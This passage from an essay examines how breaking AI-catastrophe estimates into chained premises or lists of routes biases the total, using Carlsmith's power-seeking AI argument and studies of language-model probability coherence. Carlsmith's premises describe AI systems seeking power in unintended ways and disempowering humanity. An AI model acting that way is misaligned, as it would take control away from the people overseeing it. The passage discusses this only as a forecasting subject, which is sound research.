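People who have thought about AI risk for years may report a probability they already hold, whatever categories a survey offers. AI Impacts makes a related argument against the idea that its respondents would have given tiny probabilities if it had shown them examples of rare events, as happened in the tournament's public survey. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. And if more thought led people to much smaller numbers, those who had thought most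 about the subject should give the lowest answers. In 2023, their median answer for extinction or disempowerment was 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

These are good reasons to doubt that the researchers' 5% is really one in a million, but they are weaker evidence that lists and categories don't matter. Someone who has thought a lot about AI catastrophe has probably read about many ways it could happen, and this may have raised their estimate, as working through scenarios did for Tetlock's foxes. Or, as Grace and colleagues point out, people may think more about the subject because they were already worried.

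Few respondents were specialists in the risk. Only about 10% described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, so the survey may have been one of the first times anyone had asked most of them to put a number on the risk. Their forecasts of AI progress also depended heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, respondents asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by given years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while those asked for the year by which it would have given probabilities of arriving implied 17 years. Neither form lists more causes or categories, but if respondents had firmly settled views, changing the form shouldn't double the waiting time.

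AI Impacts also stresses that its questions about extinction all produced medians of 5% or 10%. That is some evidence of stability, but a median can stay at a popular round number while many answers change. In the 2022 question about five outcomes, 25% of respondents gave "extremely bad" no chance and 48% gave it at least 10%. Answers at either end could have changed a lot without moving the median of 5%, yet the median would have doubled if another 3% of respondents had moved up to 10%.

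The tournament's participants probably held firmer views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to bring the specialists' and superforecasters' views closer together. But people who resist others' arguments can still be influenced by how a question divides the possibilities. Experience did not reduce the effect among the search planners, and only partly reduced it among the mechanics.

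Accuracy on other questions doesn't show which group's estimates to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Yet their median probabilities of AI causing extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight, far more than the factor of 1.2 that came from naming loss of control.

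## Does breaking AI catastrophe into steps or routes bias the total?

Analysts often build an estimate of AI risk from parts instead of estimating the total directly. They can list the steps that must all happen before a catastrophe and multiply their probabilities, or list separate routes to a catastrophe and combine their probabilities. People who avoid extreme probabilities will tend to underestimate the total when they multiply many steps and overestimate it when they combine many routes.

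A participant in an online discussion of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, worked out how far this can go. If nobody gives a step more than 99%, a chain of a hundred steps can't have a total above 37%, even if every step is almost certain:

0.99^100 = 37%

If nobody gives a route less than 1%, a hundred independent routes have a total of at least 63%, even if every route is almost impossible:

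1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

If the routes exclude one another, the same answers add up to 100%.

The 37% and the 63% come from the same calculation, because giving each of a hundred steps a 99% chance of going right means giving each a 1% chance of going wrong. As the participant pointed out, a critic of cryonics could list everything that must go right, while a supporter could list all the ways scientists might one day reconstruct a frozen brain. Both could reach the total they wanted using moderate-looking numbers.

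Proportional errors, however, compound in a chain of steps but not in a list of routes. If an analyst underestimates each of six steps by a tenth, the product is 53% of what it should be, and more steps would lower it further. If an analyst overestimates each route by a tenth, the sum is 10% too high however many routes there are. A long list greatly inflates the total only if each route adds a roughly fixed amount to it, as happens when people never answer below 1% or when the linear formula holds.

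### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built the best-known chain of premises leading to AI catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that can plan, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science and persuasion. He estimated the probability of each premise, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

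| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
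| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind.

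He also called the product a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if one of the premises were false. For example, researchers might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even if there were little incentive to. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Participants in a later workshop on his argument thought the trillion-dollar step fit some other scenarios poorly, such as one in which AI systems gain power quietly and legally.

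To test whether the number of premises mattered, Carlsmith compressed his argument from six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. If the extra premises had lowered his total, the shorter version should have given a higher one, but its total was no higher, at 4.6%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was used to thinking in terms of six and tried to keep his answers consistent.

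### Other people's answers to the same premises

Twelve reviewers of the report gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine of them gave a single figure for each of the six premises, and eight of those nine gave a total close to the product of their six figures. These eight probably got their totals by multiplying, in which case we can't infer from the totals how they would have answered a direct question.

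The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher whose probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. We would expect a gap in this direction if chains lower the total. But his 65% may also include catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises.

The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 30% for the chain, the product of his answers to its six premises, and about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe that AI brings about. The second figure includes catastrophes outside the six premises, so it should be higher even if breaking the argument into steps had no effect on his answers.

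Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasts by superforecasters, asked a group of them to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith's account of the results, gives their medians as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They thought the first three premises more likely than he did and the last three much less likely. The fifth premise, that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to humanity losing power, lowered their product the most relative to his, because they gave it 5% and he gave it 40%.

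The medians multiply to 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times as high. This gap may not mean that the chain lowers the total, because the medians for the steps need not multiply to the median for the whole, just as the tournament's medians for separate causes need not add up. Suppose three forecasters each give 90% to a different one of three steps and 10% to the other two. Each forecaster's total is 0.9%, but the median for every step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 0.1%.

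Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their own answers gave a different result from estimating the whole at once, and in which direction. This is a better check because it compares two estimates of the same event by the same person. It still can't replace asking a separate group that never sees the premises, since someone who has just estimated six probabilities already has a good idea of their product.

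The superforecasters also answered a simpler question. If artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks) exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They gave a 40% chance that it will exist by 2070, so the chance of both is about 2.4%, compared with 1% for the six premises. But the 2.4% estimate covers another 130 years and a different kind of AI system, so the difference may have nothing to do with the number of steps.

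### The "multiple-stage fallacy"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" in response to an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have meant a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

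Yudkowsky blamed three errors for low totals of this kind:

- Analysts estimate each step on its own, or fail to revise their views enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened.
- They overlook other ways to reach the same outcome.
- People prefer middling probabilities, so every extra step lowers the total.

A hypothetical candidate who must pass six stages shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose the candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. The overall chance of passing any given stage is then 50%, and multiplying six of these together gives 1.6%. But the actual chance of passing all six is 11%, because a strong candidate is likely to pass them all. A candidate who has passed four is probably strong and has a 72% chance of passing the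 last two.

Silver's forecast doesn't prove that chains of steps usually mislead people. Unlikely things sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable at the start. The markets' 74% is better evidence that the probabilities for the later stages were too low, although it also came from people's judgments.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the same criticism in his review of Carlsmith's report. If people express reasonable-sounding uncertainty by giving each of n premises a probability of about 50%, the total is about 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Soares noted that Carlsmith's 5% fell between these figures and worried that it came largely from the argument's structure.

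We can use the linear formula to estimate how much a preference for middling answers could have lowered Carlsmith's total. Each premise is a yes-or-no question, so the equal share is 50%, and an answer of 95% is possible only if w is at most 0.1. Correcting all six answers for a w of 0.1 raises the total from 5.1% to 5.6%. If w were 0.3 for the first five premises and zero for the last, the corrected total would be 5.7%.

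The correction is small because two of his answers were 40%, and a pull towards 50% would have raised those while lowering the others. Such a pull also couldn't have turned a belief above 50% into an answer of 40%. If his total was far too low, the main reason must be something else, such as other routes to catastrophe, revising his views too little after assuming each premise, or mistaken views about AI.

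Soares's own answers also suggest that the number of steps explains little of the disagreement. He gave the premises in the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He then predicted that using six premises would lower his total, and it fell to 69%. This isn't a fair experiment, because he expected the drop, but eight percentage points is small compared with the difference between 77% and 5%. Soares thought that a gap that large reflected real disagreement about AI.

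Soares also objected to Carlsmith's check for framing effects. Carlsmith had restated the premises positively, so that humanity would be safe if any one of six things happened, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But this only subtracts each of the original answers from 100%, so catastrophe still requires all six things to go wrong. Soares suggested also writing an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. With invented probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for three such requirements, the chance of survival would be 22.5%.

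Carlsmith replied that humanity would have some chance of surviving even if one of those requirements failed. A chain of requirements for survival can therefore omit other ways to survive, just as a chain for catastrophe can omit other routes to catastrophe. Writing out both arguments would at least show whether a person's estimates are consistent. If someone gives catastrophe 5% in one argument and survival 22.5% in the other, one or both estimates must be badly wrong.

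### In defence of multiplying

Other critics pointed out that multiplying the steps is always valid if each probability takes the earlier steps into account:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

An analyst who uses the right probabilities will get the right total however many steps there are. The fallacy is using the wrong probabilities or treating a step as necessary when it isn't.

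Yudkowsky had cited a cryonics estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman as an extreme example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each of his probabilities had assumed nothing earlier went wrong, and that he saw only one serious path to revival. He had also hoped cryonics would work. But he conceded that it is very hard to imagine having watched several unlikely steps succeed. The first version of his estimate had so many "other" categories that it gave a 75% chance of failure for unnamed reasons, a problem he said he corrected in a later version.

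Kaufman thinks that breaking a question into steps is generally a good method. Companies use it to predict what share of people will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people continue from each stage to the next. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final rate. A participant in the Good Judgment forecasting project likewise recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down "all the time". But companies can measure their rates on many past customers, and tournament forecasters soon learn whether they were right, while Carlsmith could do neither with his premises.

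Carlsmith argued that some claims require many things to happen, and that asking a single question could hide how much has to happen. For example, someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should estimate the probability of each part. He thought any argument for AI catastrophe needs at least three parts: people build powerful AI, making it safe is hard, and they fail to make it safe. Where one underlying cause connects several steps, he suggested making that cause a separate premise. In the election example, the analyst would first estimate how likely it is that the candidate is strong.

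### When a list inflates the total

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an online post, describes the opposite mistake. Someone who wants an event to seem likely can split it into many routes, slightly overestimate the probability of each and add them up. According to the post, people rarely do this with explicit numbers. More often they call the case for an event "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine a high total.

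This criticism applies only if the probabilities of the routes are overestimated. A disaster that could happen in ten ways, each with a probability of 3%, is a serious danger, and someone who considers only the most obvious way will miss most of the risk. We can't tell from the number of routes alone whether listing them has corrected an oversight or inflated the total.

A single step in a chain can also happen in several ways. Lifland argued that Carlsmith's premises lead people to ask whether a particular AI system will take over, when they should ask whether every developer will avoid building one that does. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is about 65%, but someone who pictures a single company might answer 10%.

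Asking about each developer separately would prevent that mistake but could cause another. Suppose the true chance for each is 1% and people answer 5%. Their answers would imply a 40% chance that at least one developer releases a dangerous system, when the true chance is just under 10%. Multiplying this 40% by the other steps would give a total about four times too high. A chain can therefore make the total too high or too low, depending on which steps contain long lists.

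### Risk models since 2025

Recent models of AI risk often combine chains of steps with lists of routes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach developed at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Analysts write scenarios, split each one into factors that experts can estimate, and combine the estimates into a measure of risk.

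*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides each of nine kinds of cyberattack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The researchers then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. The estimates came partly from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see how the rest of the group answered and can then revise their figures.

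Suppose such a model covers 100 criminal groups that each attempt 10 attacks a year. An attack must pass five steps, and each success costs the victim $1 million. If each step has a 60% chance of success, 7.8% of attacks succeed and the expected yearly loss is $78 million. If the experts instead estimate 50% for each step, the estimated loss falls to $31 million. But if they also double both the number of groups and the number of attacks per group, it rises to $125 million. The numbers of groups and attacks have no upper limit, so overestimating them can easily outweigh underestimating the chance of success at each step.

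Some of the error may cancel when researchers compare the risk with and without AI. If experts estimate an attack's chance of success at half its true value in both cases, they will still be right about how many times more often attacks succeed with AI, but their estimate of the loss in dollars will be half what it should be. The increase that AI causes may therefore be more trustworthy as a ratio than as a dollar amount, provided the experts are off by the same factor in both cases.

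Nine models can't cover every kind of cyberattack, so adding up their results would leave out some attacks, much as the shortened fault trees left out reasons why a car might not start. The total could therefore be too low even if the experts overestimated all nine scenarios. Analysts could report it as the risk from those nine scenarios, not as the risk from AI-assisted cybercrime in general.

SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* explains how the researchers connect these models to measurements of AI. They first estimate the risk without AI, then choose indicators such as benchmark scores and ask experts how a given score would change each factor. They can then update the estimate when a new AI model scores higher. But any distortion from the original split would remain in every update, as it would in AI Impacts' repeated surveys.

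A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* asked whether this method is more accurate than telling experts what an AI model can do and asking them for the yearly risk. The reader also doubted that the risk model could handle feedback, since a very profitable attack would attract many more criminals, while heavy losses would make companies improve their defences. Krys replied for the project, agreeing that the fixed structure was probably the risk model's biggest drawback and saying that time and the cost of cybersecurity experts had limited the work. Krys was "not confident" that asking for the total would do better, but described this as an intuition.

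Researchers could test that intuition by asking one group of experts to estimate each factor and another to estimate only the total. For common types of attack, they could then compare both groups' answers with companies' actual losses. The result might not hold for catastrophes, but it would show whether splitting the question makes estimates of common attacks more accurate.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The study was meant to help governments and companies set priorities, which doesn't require a total, but readers may be tempted to calculate one.

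If each of the 24 risks had a probability of exactly 5% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. If the catastrophes could only happen together, it would be 5%. They can't all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities would add up to 120%. The separate ratings are compatible with a total anywhere from slightly over 5% to 100%, so we can infer very little from them about the overall danger.

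Even a ranking could be less reliable if experts are reluctant to give low answers, since under the linear formula a w of 0.1 turns a probability near zero into an answer of about 5%. The study's lowest ratings could therefore reflect real danger or just the way people answer such questions. The researchers could learn more by including a few risks that everyone agrees are remote, and by asking some experts only for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks will cause a catastrophe.

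## Do language models give different forecasts when outcomes are split?

People increasingly ask language models for the kind of probability that experts gave in these surveys. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that models already serve as judgment assistants and as stand-ins for participants in psychology experiments. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting systems built on language models as competitive with expert human forecasters. An analyst could ask such a system about fifty routes to an AI catastrophe in a few minutes, and if it tended to overestimate each route, the total would be very high.

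A model's answers can break the rules of probability in ways that people's answers usually don't. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, their probabilities should total 100%. Totals of 71% and 114% are both incoherent, but only the second resembles the totals people usually give. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found incoherent answers in models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and compared them with the noise and sampling accounts of human judgment. Many later tests also measure incoherence in general, so they don't show whether splitting an event raises its judged probability.

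### Three labels, asked about separately

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two systems in September 2026. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model that anyone can download. The test used 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, the second sentence in a pair could follow from the first, contradict it or do neither.

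When the researchers asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's added up to 71% on average, and to less than 100% for 132 items.

Qwen's low total depended on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. They had measured how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" rather than "no". When they instead asked it to write down a probability, its average for a single label was about 34%, which gives a total of about 103%, not reliably different from 100%. The written figure is more relevant to analysts who ask a chatbot for a forecast, because they normally use the number it writes. But Qwen's written answers were very coarse, and 70% of them were either 5% or 95%.

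### "A or B" against "not C"

Li and colleagues also described the same event in two ways. If the labels are A, B and C, then "not C" and "A or B" cover the same cases. Support theory predicts that "A or B" will be judged at least as probable as "not C", and that separate probabilities for A and B will add up to at least the probability given to "A or B". For each way of asking, a coherent system's probabilities for the three possible pairs of labels must average 66.7%.

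| How the researchers asked | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, from its first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not C" | 66.7% | 67.4% | 49.8% |
| "A or B", one answer | 66.7% | 62.4% | 43.5% |
| A and B separately, added up | 66.7% | 76.1% | 47.7% |

Naming the two labels lowered the answer in both systems, which is the opposite of an unpacking effect. Asking about each label separately then raised the total by 14 percentage points for Jev and 4 for Qwen, as support theory predicts.

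This test was unlikely to show an unpacking effect because every question began by defining all three labels, so a system asked about "not C" could hardly overlook A or B. Naming the rival business schools didn't raise people's answers either. A fairer test would describe an event in general terms, such as "the company fails," and name its causes in only one version.

Jev's answers also allow a rough test of the pull towards equal shares. Li and colleagues asked it which of the three labels applied, as well as asking about each one separately. The equal share is 33.3% in the three-way question and 50% in a yes-or-no question. Jev's average for a label was necessarily 33.3% in the first format and was 38.0% in the second, so the linear formula gives:

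w = (38.0 − 33.3)/(50 − 33.3) = 0.28

With the same w, the predicted average for an event that covers two labels is 62.0%, which is close to Jev's 62.4% for "A or B" but not to its 67.4% for "not C". A w of 0.28 also allows no answer below 14% or above 86%, and some of Jev's answers were 1% or 99%, so it can't describe every individual answer. Qwen's first-word answers moved the other way, averaging 23.8% for a single label. Jev's averages are compatible with a pull towards equal shares, but the experiment changed the type of question along with the number of categories.

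### Betting against a model

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by how much money someone could make from it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

The researchers gave 15 models a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They measured returns in standard deviations and divided them into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or higher. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "below 0" or "between −1 and 1". They asked each question in a new session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

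In one example, a model gave 40.00% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. If these probabilities were prices for contracts that pay $1 if the return falls in the stated range, a bettor could buy the two narrow contracts for 78.33 cents and sell the wide one for 81.67 cents. As with the Münster temperature contracts, the payouts cancel out, so the bettor keeps 3.34 cents whatever the return, or 1.11 cents per contract.

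These questions do split outcomes into parts, and here the whole received a higher probability than the sum of its parts, the reverse of the Münster result. But this is a single example, which Andrews and Sarkar chose because it was particularly incoherent. The guaranteed profit is positive whether the whole or the sum of its parts is too high, so the averages don't show which was more common.

The average profit per dollar of contracts ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 20 cents means that making the model's 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by at least 20 percentage points.

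Models with more coherent answers also tended to be more accurate. The correlation between the coherence and accuracy rankings was 0.91, although the models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, which could have affected the accuracy ranking.

Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of questions of equal size. Some sets contained every part of one event, while others contained parts of several events. The complete sets gave higher profits, by 0.10 cents when the questions linked two stocks and 0.21 cents when they linked two days. This doesn't show that splitting changed the model's answers, because a complete set adds one more equation that the answers can fail to satisfy.

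GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the guaranteed profit, and some other remarks increased it about tenfold. When the model answered all 14 questions together, the profit fell almost to zero. Its answers could still have depended on the four ranges, because Andrews and Sarkar didn't test any others.

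### Forecasts of real events

Yuan and colleagues, whose main aim was to reconcile inconsistent forecasts, tested GPT-5.1 with web search. They took forecasting questions about real events from a collection called ForecastBench and had another model write alternatives so that exactly one event in each set had to happen. GPT-5.1 then forecast each event separately.

The squared difference between the total and 1 averaged 0.120 for questions from prediction markets and 0.328 for questions based on data such as share prices and economic statistics. These averages correspond to typical errors of about 35 and 57 percentage points in the total. Squaring treats errors above and below 100% alike, so totals of 157% and 43% would count equally.

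GPT-5.1 did better when it forecast only an event and its opposite, with average squared errors of 0.077 on the market questions and 0.016 on the data questions. If the errors in separate answers were independent and averaged zero, the squared error of a total would grow in proportion to the number of questions. For the market questions, the increase from 0.077 to 0.120 is about what we would expect from adding a third question. For the data questions, the increase from 0.016 to 0.328 would require about 40 questions in each set, so many answers within a set probably erred in the same direction.

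That direction could be upwards, as in people, or downwards, as in Qwen's first-word answers. The comparison also covers different questions, because 1,580 opposites but only 369 sets of alternatives passed the researchers' checks. Publishing the average total for each type of question would show whether GPT-5.1 shared the human pattern.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tested models on prediction-market events, is more favourable. Based on checks with 100 events, it describes most models as already reliable at handling mutually exclusive outcomes. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

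### Models that don't show the human pattern

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) make the clearest comparison with people in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They gave GPT-5 a set of 78 questions that people had answered shortly before the 2020 American presidential election. They ran the model 553 times, each time telling it to answer as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the participants.

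Some questions were about which candidate would win each of two states, such as Ohio and Michigan. With two candidates, there are four possible combinations, and their probabilities should add up to 100%. The people's totals were off by 125 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's were off by about 0.1. A total can't be more than 100 points too low, so some of the people's totals must have been above 200%.

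GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, which may have helped it keep the total at 100%. It may also have had information about who won, although its instructions were to answer as if the result were unknown. It still broke other rules of probability. In 18.7% of its answers to "A or B" questions, it rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two events alone, compared with 57.5% of people's answers.

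Testing a survey on simulated respondents can mislead researchers. GPT-5 had the participants' personal details and the same questions, but no one could have predicted from its answers that real people's totals would be so high. A researcher who tested a list of AI scenarios this way could wrongly conclude that the list wouldn't inflate people's estimates.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, also found little sign of inflated totals. Most of the study is about eliciting several estimates of the same probability, which doesn't split the event. But one experiment gave four models problems with three options, exactly one of which was correct.

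| How Jhang asked about the three options | Average total |
|---|---|
| Together, with an instruction to make them add up to 100% | 102.6% |
| Together, without that instruction | 101.1% |
| In separate sessions | 100.3% |

People's totals usually rise when they judge possibilities separately, but these models' average total was closest to 100% when they did so. That average combines totals that were too high with others that were too low. Rescaling the separate answers to total 100% reduced their average error from 8.4 to 7.0 percentage points, so many individual totals must have differed from 100%. Each model also saw only 16 problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about open-ended forecasts.

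### What a direct test would change

These experiments test parts and wholes, but none presents the same forecast with two different sets of categories, as Fox and Clemen did with the stock indices. Andrews and Sarkar's materials could easily be adapted to do this. A model could divide 100% among three ranges below zero and one above it in one session, and among one range below zero and three above it in another. If the model kept no memory between sessions, it could answer both versions, so researchers wouldn't need to compare different groups. If the probability it gave to a loss rose with the number of ranges below zero, that would be direct evidence of partition dependence.

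In studies of "batching", "partition" means dividing items into groups that a model judges together, rather than splitting an outcome into parts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, divided 2,000 unrelated items, such as social media comments, into random groups of 25 and had models judge each group in a single prompt. In models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, changing the groups altered 11–22% of decisions about whether comments were harmful and whether students' short answers were correct, so other items in a prompt can affect a judgment. Jev showed no such effect when Li and colleagues sent it all ten questions about an item at once, as its answers changed no more than when they repeated a question.

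### Probabilities below one percent

None of these experiments measured the effect of splitting an event with a probability below 1%. Andrews and Sarkar let models answer to four decimal places, but their events weren't rare. One of the rarest was a return below −1 on each of two days, which would happen about 2.5% of the time if returns followed a bell curve and the days were independent. GPT-5 had to answer the election questions in whole percentages.

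Jev also answers in whole percentages, and none of its 4,320 yes-or-no answers was below 1%. Li and colleagues cite another test in which it never answered zero in 2.4 million attempts. If an analyst asked Jev about twenty routes to a disaster and added up the answers, the total would probably be at least 20% however unlikely the routes were. The same problem arises with people who never write less than 1%.

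The usual measures of incoherence can also miss large relative errors in small probabilities. Suppose a model gives a disaster a probability of 0.1%, then gives 0.1% to each of ten separate routes that together make up the disaster. The routes add up to 1%, ten times the probability given to the disaster itself. A bettor could buy the contract on the disaster and sell the contracts on the ten routes for a guaranteed profit of 0.9 cents, or about 0.08 cents per dollar of contracts. That is less than half the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models.

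Researchers would therefore need to report the ratio of the sum of the parts to the whole, and use events that models can't look up. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Li and colleagues' 3,360 requests to Jev cost less than eight cents in total.

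## Which ways of asking reduce the distortion?

An analyst who needs a probability for a catastrophe can ask about it as a whole or ask about each possible cause, and either choice can distort the answer. People asked about the whole tend to overlook some causes. When they estimate each cause separately, the total tends to be too high, even if they already knew all the causes. A gap between the two answers therefore doesn't show which one is wrong.

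The argument for listing causes is strongest when people have probably overlooked some of them. A pandemic specialist estimating the total risk to humanity may know little about volcanoes or AI, and a list at least brings those risks to mind. Even the experienced mechanics gave too little weight to the causes missing from their fault tree.

The argument for a single question is strongest when people already know every part. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) asked 50 British intelligence analysts which of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, a fictional detainee belonged to. The analysts read each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about its members, so they couldn't have forgotten a possibility. Half of them also used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard technique for checking each piece of evidence against every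 hypothesis. The probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% in the group that used the technique and 154% in the group that didn't. The probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" together added up to 95% in the first group and 98% in the second.

Mandel and colleagues also report figures from Mandel's 2005 study of terrorism. When students judged the probability of attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else separately, the total averaged 2.4 times the forecast for terrorism as a whole. "Anyone else" covers every remaining attacker, so the split added no new danger, though naming Al Qaeda may have made the threat more vivid.

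An analyst can try to remind people of the possible causes without asking about each one, by showing them a list and then asking only for the total. Hill's search planners barely changed their overall estimate after judging the parts, but a fairer test would use people who had not yet given a total.

### Changing the question

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo reported in 1988 that managers neglected the "all other" category less when they worked from a longer list of causes. Analysts could also ask people to add to the list themselves, which avoids giving hints. They should probably ask for only two or three additions, since Ofir found that having to think of many causes can make the remaining ones seem rare. Nobody has seen humanity die out the way managers have seen businesses fail, so even a long list of catastrophes may omit the most important one.

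A second remedy is to describe the event and its alternative in equal detail, in line with Redelmeier and colleagues' advice to doctors. This makes it harder for an analyst to raise the estimate of a risk by describing only the ways it could happen. Equal detail is a fair way to present two sides of an argument, but it is a poor starting point for estimating a rare event. Suppose a museum lists five ways a painting could be damaged in transit and five ways it could arrive safely. If each gets its own category, damage has an equal share of 50%, however careful the couriers are. With a true probability of 0.1% and a w of 0.1, the linear formula gives a total of 5.1%.

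Training can make answers more consistent. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, briefly taught 43 analysts to organise the information in a problem. Their estimates then followed the rules of probability more closely. The test came immediately after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

For quantities such as prices, a questioner can ask for values, called quantiles, instead of the probabilities of fixed ranges. For example, instead of asking how likely the dollar is to be worth 80 to 85 roubles, the questioner asks what value the dollar has a 5% chance of falling below, then asks for the values at 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues) compared the two formats among 1,147 people. The correlation between people's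 accuracy in one survey and their accuracy in another was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for fixed ranges. Quantiles were therefore better for identifying good forecasters, although some people gave values in an impossible order, such as a higher value at 25% than at 50%.

Zhu and colleagues tested reliability, so their results don't show whether quantiles remove partition dependence. The question format can also change the answer, as it did in AI Impacts' forecasts of when machines could do every task. A yes-or-no catastrophe has no quantiles, though an analyst could ask for the death toll that the century's worst disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. That quantile is far more extreme than the 5% and 95% quantiles in the experiment.

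In a related method, people set every boundary themselves, so the questioner supplies no ranges that could influence the answer. Someone forecasting inflation names a rate that they think the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below, then divides each half in the same way. But it takes ten halvings to reach a probability of about 0.1%, and a mistake in an early one affects all the later ones.

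### Asking for a range of probabilities

People who are unsure of a probability might do better to give a lower and an upper limit. Someone with no idea whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week could answer "between 14% and 50%", which covers the answers from both a seven-way and a two-way division of the week. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009), some people did widen their intervals when the categories suggested by the question conflicted with the correct ones, but overall the intervals in both studies still depended on the partition. *Elicitation*, a chapter in an introduction to imprecise probabilities, adds that asking for two limits gives people no criterion for choosing them, so one person may give the limits of what is conceivable and another the limits of what is plausible.

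The statistician Peter Walley proposed a rule for setting the limits that doesn't depend on the categories. If an event has happened n times in N trials, the limits are:
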